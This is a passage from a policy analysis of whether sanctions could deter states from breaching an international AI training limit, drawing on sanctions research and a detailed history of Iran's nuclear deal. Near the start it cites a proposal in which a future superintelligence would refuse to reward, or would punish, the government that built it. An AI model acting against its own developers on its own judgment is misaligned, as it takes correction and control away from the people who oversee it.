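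Penalties can also be set above the gain. With p × q at 0.48, as in the worked example, the total discounted cost of sanctions must be more than twice the gain, or more than four times the gain if r is 0.5. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, calls for public agreement that the punishment for defection should exceed any advantage it brings. But Manheim relies on the future AI, rather than other states, to punish defectors. A superintelligence that shared human values would know from its training data that people had widely condemned such treachery, and it might refuse to reward its makers or even punish them.

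This idea avoids the problem of r, because the punishment comes only if the breach succeeds. It would not deter a government that expected to build an AI loyal only to that government. Manheim replies that an AI with no respect for promises would be untrustworthy for its makers too, and claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally".

### Why rivals threaten more and concede less

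The model so far treats a breach as a single event, but governments also consider how giving way in one dispute would affect the next. Drezner uses this to explain why the embargo on Iraq failed while much milder pressure on Israel worked. The embargo had almost universal support and cost Iraq about half its pre-war national income. In 1991 the US withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel until it stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused, which contributed to his defeat in the election of June 1992, and the next government accepted the American terms in August.

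Drezner attributes the difference to conflict expectations, meaning how often the two sides expect to clash in the future. A state that gives in to an adversary loses whatever it concedes, and also strengthens the adversary and encourages it to try again. These further effects matter less between friendly states, so the target can concentrate on the cost of the sanctions.

The sender, by contrast, will threaten an adversary even if sanctions would hurt both sides almost equally, because it would rather have a costly deadlock than let a rival get its way. It will threaten a friend only if sanctions would hurt the friend much more than the sender. The model therefore predicts that rivals will threaten each other often but win only small concessions, while friends will make few threats but win large concessions. Drezner (1998) tested these predictions statistically in *Conflict expectations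 and the paradox of economic coercion* and found strong support for them.

The US and China expect to clash over much else, which makes a threat of sanctions less likely to deter a breach of an AI agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in a hawkish American analysis, write that China favours international arms control on AI because it intends to cheat, while the rule of law would make Americans comply. A US government that shared this view would be quick to threaten sanctions, but China would be reluctant to yield because it would expect the US to use any concession against it later.

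However, Drezner's model concerns demands, and deterrence requires a smaller concession from the target. A state that never builds a hidden data centre does not visibly back down, and it can present its restraint as keeping a promise that its rival has also made. If the rival has discovered the site and publicly demanded its closure, closing it looks like a defeat. Rivalry should therefore hinder attempts to reverse a breach more than attempts to prevent one.

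Successful threats are also easy to overlook. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they begin. Most successes should therefore come at the threat stage, and the cases in which governments impose sanctions should include a disproportionate number of stubborn targets. This complicates any estimate of how often sanctions succeed, which is the subject of the next section.

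### Why the threat needs a promise to stop

Making a threat credible is only half the task. The target must also believe that it will avoid sanctions if it complies. The deterrence condition can include this with one more term, f, the chance that sanctions fall on a state that has kept the rules:

B > [p × q × (1 − r) − f] × Σ δ^t c

In the worked example with r at zero, an f of 0.2 reduces the deterrent from 17.7 to 10.3, so the threat no longer prevents a breach worth 15. If the target thinks sanctions are equally likely whether or not it complies, the threat has no deterrent effect, however severe the sanctions are.

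Measures that make a threat more believable can make the promise less believable. Pauly (2025), in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to the same book, calls this the assurance dilemma. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, likewise argue that a successful coercer needs both a credible threat and a credible promise, and that a reputation for restraint makes the promise more credible. A powerful state can easily convince others that it can punish them, but it has more difficulty convincing them that it will stop.

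Pauly identifies three reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does. First, the sender may attach several demands to one penalty. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders believed that giving up their nuclear programme would bring no relief, because the sanctions were also a response to apartheid. Second, the target may face several senders, and satisfying one may not stop another from punishing it. Third, the target may fear that a concession will reveal past violations and invite new demands. Iraq's disclosures in the 1990s tended to match what its leaders thought outsiders already knew. Saddam Hussein told advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and Iraq stopped cooperating when its leaders concluded that nothing would get the sanctions lifted.

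A threat without a believable promise of relief for compliance can also provoke the target. Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the US before the US cut off supplies in 1941. According to Pauly, Japanese negotiators offered significant concessions that autumn, but the Roosevelt administration responded with further demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would never end and chose war. Pauly accepts that a fanatical and militaristic government bears much of the responsibility, but the case is a warning about cutting a great power off from something it considers essential.

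Libya is a more hopeful example. In 2003 the US and Britain persuaded Muammar Qaddafi to give up Libya's nuclear programme, partly by keeping potential spoilers out of the talks and by privately sharing what they already knew about the programme. Qaddafi could then admit to it without giving them new grounds for punishment. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to overthrow him, which gave other governments a reason to distrust such promises. Reassurance is still possible after a bad precedent, since Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

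The US has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022 because of general military and technological rivalry. If China expects those restrictions to continue whether or not it complies with an AI agreement, a threat to cut off chips would add little deterrence from the start. The threat would deter more effectively if the agreement first relaxed some of the restrictions, named the breaches that would bring them back, and committed the US to lift them again once inspectors had confirmed that China had remedied the breach, even if the two countries were still in dispute over Taiwan or trade.

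## How often sanctions change what states do

The most widely quoted estimate is that sanctions work about a third of the time. It comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a study by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg. The third edition (2007) covers 204 attempts since the First World War and rates 70 of them, or 34%, as successes.

Each attempt gets two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. An attempt counts as a success if the two scores multiply to at least 9, which requires a 3 or better on both. If the sender got everything it wanted (4) but sanctions contributed little (2), the product is 8 and the attempt counts as a failure. A partial result (3) to which sanctions contributed substantially (3) counts as a success, so the 34% success rate includes many partial results.

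The rate also depends on what the sender demanded:

| What the sender wanted | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest policy change | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| A change of regime or a move to democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| An end to a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weaker armed forces in the target state | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Another major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |

Sanctions that sought major changes have succeeded in at most three cases in ten. Giving up a national AI programme would be a major change, though closing one undeclared server room might count as a modest one.

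### Who gets the credit

The political scientist Robert Pape thought even a success rate of one third was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the second edition of the same study, which listed 40 successes among 115 cases, and accepted only five, a success rate of about 4%. Of the other 35, he argued, 18 were decided by force, eight produced no concession from the target, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge.

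Pape counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the sender's demands after the sender threatened or imposed sanctions, and no other explanation for the concession was more credible. Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace military force, while the original study examined whether they contributed to a result, including results that force also helped bring about.

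The relevant question for an AI agreement depends on the violator. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, sanctions would normally come before sabotage or air strikes, so a small state would face sanctions and the threat of force at once, and Elliott's question would apply. Few governments would believe a threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed state. Sanctions against such a state would have to succeed mostly without the threat of force, so Pape's much lower figure is more relevant.

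It is hard to tell how much credit sanctions deserve, even when no outside army is involved. In 1985 foreign banks began refusing South Africa new short-term loans because political violence had made lending there look risky. According to Kilcrease, this capital flight began before the US imposed its financial sanctions, which reinforced it. Sanctions deepened the country's isolation, but the domestic opposition to apartheid mattered more. Economic pressure alone does not deserve the credit in any of the older embargo cases that Kilcrease studied.

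### Larger datasets, same difficulty

Later researchers collected many more cases. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions data, which Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi updated in 2014, contain 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. They include threats that the sender never carried out, and they record negotiated settlements separately from concessions by the target. A settlement can give the sender nearly everything or almost nothing, so the success rate varies considerably depending on whether a researcher counts settlements as successes. Many of the cases are also trade disputes of the kind Pape excluded, in which a government loses relatively little by conceding.

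*The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) extends the largest database of sanctions to 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. The database sorts the senders' aims into nine types and records a separate outcome for each aim in a case: total success, partial success, negotiated settlement, failure or ongoing. Its creators put the success rate of sanctions in an early release at 30 to 50%, according to EXEL Magazine's *Do Sanctions Work?* (2021).

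The success rate depends on how a dataset treats "ongoing" cases. Governments seldom lift sanctions, and Yalcin and colleagues report that the share of open cases recently reached a record. If a dataset has 20 successes, 30 failures and 50 open cases, sanctions succeeded in 40% of the finished cases but only 20% of all cases. Leaving out open cases makes sanctions look more effective, because it counts targets that gave in quickly but excludes those still holding out, as Cuba has for sixty years.

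It is also unclear what counts as one case. The database's first release had 729 cases up to 2016, and the second added 306 more from the same years. Yalcin and colleagues define a case by its official documents or by media reports, so a single dispute can appear as many cases. By 2023, Russia was under dozens of separate sanctions regimes. Yalcin and colleagues warn that a rise in the number of cases does not mean an equal rise in economic impact, and the same caution applies to any percentage calculated from the cases.

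Another weakness is how the database records the aims of sanctions. It takes them from official documents, as its creators explained on the economics site VoxEU, but governments often announce demands they don't expect the target to meet, because they mainly want to show disapproval. The database records these cases as failed attempts at coercion. Sabatini and Isard (2025), writing for Chatham House, want governments to set fewer, clearer objectives and to develop a metric that covers both whether sanctions meet them and what unintended consequences they have.

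The success rate of "about a third" is therefore best read as the result of applying one scoring rule to one list of cases. The differences between cases are more useful. Modest demands succeed more often than major ones under the same rule, and most disputes over definitions don't change that.

### The cases that never appear

As Drezner argues, the targets most willing to concede do so before sanctions begin. Better coding of cases cannot fix this deeper problem. A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter.

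Suppose 100 governments consider a forbidden project and expect sanctions if they go ahead. Seventy drop the idea. Of the 30 that start, 15 stop when other states threaten sanctions. The other 15 carry on, other states sanction them, and three then stop. The success rate would be 20% (3 of 15) in a dataset of imposed sanctions, and 60% (18 of 30) in one that also included threats. The policy as a whole might have stopped as many as 88 of the 100 governments, but nobody could be sure, because some of the 70 would have lost interest anyway.

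The Global Sanctions Data Base does not record threats, so it would produce the 20% figure. The data of Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, which include threats, would produce a figure closer to 60%. Neither dataset includes governments that never started the prohibited conduct.

Selection bias can also make sanctions look more effective than they are. A list of imposed sanctions leaves out failed threats, where the target refused and the sender did nothing. Senders may also avoid disputes they expect to lose. On balance, selection probably makes sanctions look less effective than they are, but the size of the bias is unknown, so a poor visible record doesn't justify assuming a large hidden success.

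### Nuclear programmes that never began

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) studies nuclear nonproliferation, the field closest to AI limits. It finds that since the late 1970s US sanctions have been ineffective at halting nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but have deterred other states from starting one.

The late 1970s matter because Congress then made the threat of sanctions credible. Laws passed in 1976 and 1977 required the US to cut off aid to countries that traded in the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium without accepting full international safeguards. Governments that relied on American aid, trade or protection could now see the penalty in advance, and Miller argues that this kept them from pursuing nuclear weapons. Those that still pursued them were mostly inward-looking regimes with few ties to the US and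 therefore little to lose. Sanctions were then imposed on the states least likely to respond to them, which is why the record of imposed sanctions looks so bad.

Miller supports this with a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2001 and with the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. Both depended heavily on the US, began weapons programmes before the threat was well established, and gave way under American pressure. The theory allows for these exceptions because both were vulnerable states that had underestimated the risk.

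Miller claims that sanctions contributed to the decline in new nuclear programmes. This is easier to believe than the stronger claim that they caused it, because other things changed in the same period. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and American security guarantees gave several capable countries less reason to want a bomb.

If the same pattern held for AI, the threat of sanctions would be most effective at keeping new countries out of frontier development, because most states import their AI chips and would have a lot to lose. It would be less effective against the US and China. Companies in both countries have already trained models above the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, so a limit would require them to stop something under way, and Miller finds that sanctions have a poor record at that. The US and China also depend less on other countries' goodwill than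 any other state does.

This lesson applies less well to AI, however. Starting a nuclear programme is easy to recognise because few countries have a commercial reason to build an enrichment plant, whereas many have a commercial reason to build a large data centre. A state could buy the chips for lawful purposes and then break the limit within days. To deter states from starting, the penalty would have to apply to a step before the training run, such as keeping chips outside monitored sites.

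Credibility would also take time to build. The American threat was credible because the US had imposed sanctions repeatedly as well as legislated for them, though it did not always follow through. It cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over the country's enrichment programme, then restored it two years later because it wanted Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. An AI agreement would begin with no record of enforcement. If the senders waived sanctions on the first violator because they needed its help with something else, later violators would infer that q, the chance of sanctions after detection, was lower than the treaty implied.

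### What separates success from failure in 20 US cases

Overall success rates do little to explain why some sanctions work. To examine this, Kilcrease compares 20 American cases on 11 criteria, and rates five as successes, six as mixed and nine as failures. The successes are South Africa, Libya twice (once for terrorism and once for its weapons programmes), Iran before its 2015 nuclear deal, and the controls on selling AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.

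Kilcrease chose the 20 cases partly for their range of effectiveness, so the five successes are not a measure of how often sanctions work in general. Comparing the cases can still show which conditions tend to go with success. The table counts the successes at each level of five criteria.

| Criterion | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and realistic goals | 5 of 7 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
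| Relief tied to the target's behaviour | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 12 |
| Control of a chokepoint | 2 of 4 | 3 of 13 | 0 of 3 |
| Cooperation by non-allied states | 1 of 1 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 12 |
| Cooperation by allies | 1 of 4 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The successful and failed cases differed most in their goals. All five successes had clear, realistic goals, and none of the nine failures did. A realistic goal could still be ambitious, as ending apartheid was. Demands that threatened the survival of the target's government fared worst, as in Cuba, where pressure hardened the resistance.

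Controlling supply or payments helps sanctions succeed but doesn't guarantee it. A chokepoint is a link in a supply or payment chain that few actors control and others cannot quickly replace, and Kilcrease finds that real chokepoints are rare. South Africa and Libya gave in to sanctions without one because their economies were already in trouble. The US had enormous leverage over Canada and Mexico, which send it more than three-quarters of their exports, but its tariff campaign against them still counts as a failure.

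Sanctions are reversible if the target can get relief by changing its behaviour. In every case where coercion succeeded, relief was at least partly tied to such a change. The chip controls are the exception to reversibility because they are meant to constrain China rather than persuade it to change its behaviour.

In the military row, which the table omits, sanctions succeeded in two of the 11 cases in which the US ruled out force and three of the nine in which force was available or used. With so few cases, that difference means very little.

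These ratings are Kilcrease's own judgements, though checked with other experts, and they cover only American pressure. The cases are not independent, because Libya, Iran, Russia and Venezuela each appear twice, and China four times. Hindsight is a bigger worry, since a goal tends to look realistic once a government has achieved it. The neat split on goals may therefore partly reflect knowledge of how each case ended. Some ratings are also debatable. For example, the pressure on Iran before 2015 is rated only partly reversible, even though sanctions relief was central to the 2015 nuclear deal.

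Kilcrease's ratings have the credit problem too, because they measure whether the US achieved its goal, even if something other than sanctions was responsible. Venezuela moves from failure to mixed because American forces seized President Maduro, which is not evidence that sanctions worked. Pape's rule would probably exclude Libya's weapons programmes as well, since Qaddafi gave them up a few months after the invasion of Iraq.

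### States that relieve the target

A sanctions spoiler can undo an otherwise sound campaign. In 12 of the 20 cases, major trading partners stayed outside the coalition, and sanctions succeeded in only one of those, against Libya's weapons programmes. Cuba received about $5 billion a year in Soviet subsidies and kept trading with Canada and Western Europe. Iraq's neighbours bought its smuggled oil or overlooked the smuggling, which had earned the Iraqi government an estimated $6.6 billion by 2002.

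Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) distinguishes states that undermine sanctions by trading for profit from those that do so by giving aid for political reasons. Trade is more common, and Early finds that US allies are often among the worst offenders, partly because the alliance protects them from punishment. Aid is rarer because it costs the giver money, but a state with a strategic motive can sustain it for decades.

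Yalcin and colleagues measured how third states affected the sanctions on Russia. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the costs of trading between them. After 2022, Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries fell by about 24% relative to its trade with countries that imposed no sanctions. Its trade with China, India and Turkey rose by more than ordinary trade diversion would explain, which implies that trading with them had become cheaper or easier. This gain might offset Russia's losses, though Yalcin and colleagues advise caution with wartime data.

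Sanctioned states have also begun to help one another. A review of writing on sanctions by scholars from 71 countries, summarised in the Global Research Institute's *Sanctions and the Symphony of Power* (2024), describes a shift from "isolated defiance" to "networked resistance". Iran pioneered transferring oil between ships at sea to hide the oil's origin, according to Kilcrease, and North Korea and Russia now do the same.

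States that might undermine sanctions can be persuaded to support them. Before 2015, China went along with the pressure on Iran because it too did not want Iran to have nuclear weapons, and because American diplomats made it easier for China to move away from Iranian oil. Threats alone might not have secured China's cooperation.

### How an AI breach would score

Sanctions under an AI agreement could have clear goals. "Close this site and admit inspectors" is a demand that a government can meet and others can check, unlike "delete the model". Even a clear demand is unrealistic if the target's leaders think their survival depends on the project, as North Korea's leaders think theirs depends on nuclear weapons. So such demands would be realistic for most small or careless breaches, but probably not for a deliberate race to superintelligence.

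Advanced AI chips are easier to withhold than the goods in almost any earlier sanctions case, because oil, coal and ordinary electronics have far more sellers. But withholding chips affects only future purchases, and a violator that is itself a main supplier could withhold its own supplies in return.

Third states would matter at least as much as they did in the sanctions on Iraq or Russia, and some could help a violator without shipping anything, by renting it computing time over the internet. If the US and China both wanted the breach reversed, few other countries could replace what they withheld. If either was the violator, or was protecting one, the case would fall into the group of 12 in which sanctions succeeded only once. The Iranian example suggests that fear of the breach itself could persuade reluctant states to join the sanctions, which is an argument for sharing evidence of the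 danger as well as of the violation.

Miller (2019) recommends that relief from nuclear sanctions be prompt and meaningful, backed by export credits and clear rules on what business is legal again, and suggests also lifting some non-nuclear sanctions if necessary. Relief is harder to reverse when it involves AI chips. A sender can let a country sell oil one month and stop it the next, but it can't easily take back chips it has delivered as a reward. Delivering chips in instalments, or giving access to chips that stay in another country, would keep relief reversible, although a target might value such relief less.

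Enforcement would be a weakness. None of the eight cases in which Kilcrease found severe implementation problems succeeded. The main US sanctions and export control agencies have a combined budget of about $500 million, while American financial institutions spend up to $60 billion a year on complying with sanctions, so the government already leaves most of the work to private firms. An AI agreement would add to this work, and its parties would have to find small, valuable shipments that are easy to resell.

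Speed is the hardest condition to meet, and none of these studies measures it. The UN kept sanctions on Libya for eleven years before lifting them, and outside pressure on South Africa built up over three decades. Both cases count as successes because the target eventually changed course. Sanctions that closed an AI programme after eleven years would also count as a success, even though the programme would have trained the models it set out to train long before then. A sender would need a test with a deadline, such as whether the site shut before its next large training run.

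## Sanctions on Iran as bargaining pressure

The closest precedent for what an AI agreement would need sanctions to do is the July 2015 deal between Iran and six other powers. Iran, which already had a large nuclear programme, accepted limits that inspectors could check, and in return it got relief from sanctions. The US left the deal three years later. By late 2026 the US and Iran had been at war, the US navy was blockading Iran's ports, and inspectors could not enter the most important nuclear sites.

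The dispute is mainly about enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power stations and to about 90% for bombs. Most of the work comes early, because the centrifuges remove most of the unwanted isotope then. Reaching 3.67%, the level the 2015 deal allowed, takes about three-quarters of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium, and reaching 60% takes about 99%. Negotiators therefore watched the "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a working weapon would take longer.

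### Seven years of pressure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006 after years of undeclared nuclear work. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and in December it imposed sanctions on nuclear and missile goods and on people and organisations connected with the programme. Iran kept enriching, and went from 164 running centrifuges in the spring of 2006 to about 3,000 by the end of 2007. A research institute estimated that by February 2009 Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for one bomb if it enriched the material further, according to a timeline by the broadcaster KTVZ.

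A 2010 UN resolution linked Iran's energy income to its nuclear programme. Kilcrease argues that this gave later American measures much of their legitimacy. That year Congress also threatened to penalize foreign firms that invested in Iranian oil and gas, and most large Western energy companies left. Their departure reduced Iran's future production capacity but barely affected its sales at the time.

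The 2012 measures targeted Iran's oil sales. A new US law threatened to penalize foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, which handled most oil payments. Countries could protect their banks by steadily buying less Iranian oil. American officials negotiated these reductions with China, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, and asked Saudi Arabia to have spare oil ready. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in March. In July the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and barred European insurers from covering tankers that carried it. The insurance ban also made it hard for Asian buyers to insure shipments, because European insurers covered about 95% of the world's tankers, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Iran’s oil exports not expected to increase significantly despite recent negotiations* (2013). Exports fell below a million barrels a day that month, then partly recovered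 as Asian governments began guaranteeing the ships themselves.

Iran exported 2.5 million barrels of crude a day in 2011 but only 1.1 million in the first nine months of 2013. Its income from oil and gas exports fell from $118 billion in the year to March 2012 to about $56 billion two years later, according to IMF figures in Eurasia Review's *Iran Energy Profile*. Much of the remaining income was stuck in foreign accounts. The economy shrank by 9% in the two years to March 2014.

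Sanctions failed to constrain Iran's nuclear programme, which kept growing. By November 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, though fewer than half were enriching, and it had been producing uranium enriched to 20% since 2010. Its breakout time was two to three months. The sanctions were useful because they gave Iran a lot to gain from a deal.

### What each side gave

Iran and the six powers (the US, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached an interim deal on 24 November 2013. Iran stopped enriching above 5%, began to dilute or convert its 20% uranium, installed no more centrifuges and let inspectors visit its enrichment plants daily. In return it received $4.2 billion of its frozen oil money in instalments and some relief on other trade. The limits on oil sales stayed. According to a Senate Energy Committee document, a US official told Congress that crude exports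 would remain more than 60% below their 2011 level. Iran could not use the talks to build up its programme, and the other side kept most of its leverage, which mattered because the negotiators needed two extensions to finish.

Under the final deal, Iran cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100 for ten years and could enrich with 5,060 of them. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it. It sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and removed the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium. These steps lengthened its breakout time to about a year. The US, the EU and the UN lifted their nuclear-related sanctions only on 16 January 2016, the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done the required work (EIA, *Iran’s petroleum production expected to increase as sanctions are lifted*, 2016).

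### Why Iran agreed

Economic hardship is the usual explanation for why Iran made a deal, and the timing supports it. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 on a promise of economic recovery and sanctions relief, and the interim deal followed within six months. Kilcrease adds that sanctions built support for negotiations among the Iranian middle class. A Congressional Research Service report, extracted in USIP's *Impact of Sanctions on Iran*, says only that sanctions "arguably contributed". Hardship cannot be the whole explanation, because Iran's oil exports fell even further after 2018 and no deal followed.

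Military threats probably helped. American sanctions officials who took part in the talks have called the threat of strikes essential to their leverage, according to Kilcrease. Iran seems to have taken such threats seriously. In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN that Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20% for a bomb. Iran kept its stock below that amount by converting some of it into reactor fuel material, but it continued to install centrifuges.

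The talks began before Rouhani's election, though his election made them easier. American and Iranian officials had met secretly in Oman in 2012, while Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was still president, and Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had the final say before and after the election. The change of president also isn't really a rival explanation to sanctions, because the state of the economy helped Rouhani win.

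The American concession on enrichment deserves more credit than it usually gets. For years the US had insisted that Iran stop enriching. In March 2013, three months before Rouhani's election, American diplomats in Oman indicated that they could consider a small enrichment programme under strict inspection. Iran had refused to stop since 2006, however much pressure it faced, but it accepted a cap within months of serious talks. When the US demanded zero enrichment again in 2018 and 2025, Iran refused.

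The concession alone is unlikely to have persuaded Iran to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges and give up nearly all its enriched uranium. Most plausibly, sanctions gave Iran a reason to bargain and the concession made the American terms acceptable, but one case can't show how much each contributed. Sanctions did little to change Iran's behavior outside its nuclear program. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2019) found that Iran supported armed groups abroad and developed missiles whether sanctions were in force, suspended or reimposed.

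### The US exit

Iran benefited from the 2015 nuclear deal. According to the Congressional Research Service, its oil exports returned almost to their old level and its economy grew by about 7% a year in 2016 and 2017. But the recovery fell short of what Iran had hoped for, because large banks and energy companies stayed away. They feared fines like the $8.9 billion that the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay in 2014 for violations that included dealings with Iran. They also feared that sanctions would return, because Congress had not repealed the sanctions laws. The president had only waived them, and a later president could end the waivers.

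President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. His administration objected that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its allies in the region, and that the deal's limits would expire. The last objection had some force, since the cap on centrifuges would have begun to lapse in early 2026. The United States now demanded, among other things, that Iran end all uranium enrichment and withdraw from Syria. European governments stayed in the deal and tried to preserve trade with Iran, with little success.

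Iran's oil exports fell from 2.8 million barrels a day to 680,000 by mid-2020, according to *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes*, a chart by the energy research group EPRINC. The pandemic accounts for part of the drop. The loss was larger than in 2012 and 2013, but this time Iran didn't negotiate a new deal. The US was asking for much more and had lost the cooperation of the other powers. It had also just shown that complying with the limits would not prevent sanctions. In the deterrence model, the chance of being sanctioned despite complying (f) had become very high.

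Iran waited a year, then put its own pressure on the other parties by exceeding the limits in steps. It passed the 300 kg and 3.67% limits in July 2019, began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. In February 2021 it also ended the extra monitoring it had accepted in 2015. Talks with the Biden administration did not revive the deal.

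Meanwhile, Iran's oil exports had recovered to about two million barrels a day by the end of 2025. Most went to China, where small refineries bought the oil at a discount. The table compares four points in this history. Its first export figure covers only crude, while the rest also include other petroleum liquids.

| Date | Exports, million barrels a day | Highest enrichment | Approximate breakout time |
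|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.1 | 20% | 2 to 3 months |
| Mid-2018 | 2.8 | 3.67% | 12 months |
| Mid-2020 | 0.7 | 4.5% | 3 to 4 months |
| 2025 | 2.0 | 60% | 1 week |

Iran was furthest from a bomb when it was selling the most oil, as one would expect if the limits on its nuclear program depended on sanctions relief in return. Pressure helped bring about this exchange, but relief was Iran's incentive to keep to it.

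### From sanctions to war

Talks resumed in April 2025, reportedly after advisers warned Khamenei that war and the economic crisis could bring down the government. US intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The US demanded an end to all enrichment and Iran refused. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the US bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. UN sanctions returned in September after Britain, France and Germany used the deal's snapback clause. Russia and China refused to recognise the move.

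Another round of talks began in February 2026. According to CFR's *What Are Iran’s Nuclear and Missile Capabilities*, Iran's foreign minister accepted that Iran should have no nuclear weapons but expected the US to lift its sanctions, while the US also wanted limits on Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. On 28 February the US and Israel went to war with Iran and killed Khamenei. Iran closed most of the Strait of Hormuz, through which the Gulf states ship their oil, and energy prices rose so sharply that the US eased some of its sanctions on Iran, as Kilcrease notes. A ceasefire began in April, but the US also imposed a naval blockade.

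In June the two governments signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the US would waive sanctions without ending them, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). IANS's *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies* (2026) reported that an American official had promised relief would depend on verified compliance. Less than two weeks later, the US waived its oil sanctions for 60 days after one day of talks. Fighting resumed in July, and the US restored the blockade on 13 July. The deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August.

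The blockade sharply reduced China's imports of Iranian oil, which sanctions had not done since 2020. *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war* (Gnana, 2026) reports that these imports had nearly halved by late August. In *The US Blockade of Iran Holds* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks concludes that almost nothing was getting through, because China's overall oil imports were about two million barrels a day lower than before the war, which is roughly what Iran used to sell. That overstates the evidence, since the closure of the strait also held up oil from Iran's neighbours. Still, it took warships to produce a fall on this scale, so the episode is weak evidence of what sanctions can do alone.

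As of early December 2026, Iran was still under American and UN sanctions and the blockade. A US official had told CNN in September that Trump would offer relief and release frozen funds only for "concrete progress" on the nuclear issue. Iran's foreign minister said on 5 December that diplomacy was still possible if the US was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

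Nobody outside Iran knows the full state of its nuclear programme. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to be operating. But the IAEA has never inspected another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and doesn't know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also cannot account for about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the US threatens to attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

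*Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*, from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the 2015 deal, argues that the strikes set Iran back more than diplomacy ever did. Iran now has no enrichment plant known to be working, which was never the case under the deal. But under the deal, inspectors knew where the uranium was. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) also reported that US intelligence agencies thought the 2025 strikes had lengthened the time Iran would need to build a weapon only from nine months to a year, and that the 2026 war did not change that estimate.

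### What carries over to an AI limit

Sanctions on Iran had time to work because enrichment is slow. The interim deal came nearly seven years after the first UN sanctions and more than 16 months after the oil embargo of July 2012. In 16 months, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete about 17 training runs at the 10^24 FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Governments facing an AI breach could not wait for a full settlement, so they would need something like the interim deal almost at once. The violator would halt large training runs and admit inspectors, and the others would release a little money or a few chips at a time while keeping the main sanctions in place.

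A freeze of that kind depends on measurement. In 2014 inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium every month, so each side could see what it was getting during the talks. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could similarly count the chips in a declared data centre and check how the operator was using them. But they could not freeze the violator's research, so the same chips might train a more capable model after a year of talks, whereas a sealed centrifuge cannot enrich any uranium. Copies of a model would also be harder to trace than Iran's missing uranium, which is a reason to keep inspectors in the country for as long as possible, even when a dispute is going badly.

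Any state that negotiates an AI limit with the US will remember that the US withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. If its reward for complying is access to American chips under licences that the next president can cancel, it will give up less in return. Relief written into law would be more dependable, though harder to get through Congress. The Iran deal also gave Iran a safeguard by putting its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage instead of destroying them. An AI agreement could do the same with surplus chips. The owner could then use them again if the other side broke its word, but it could also return to large-scale training within weeks.

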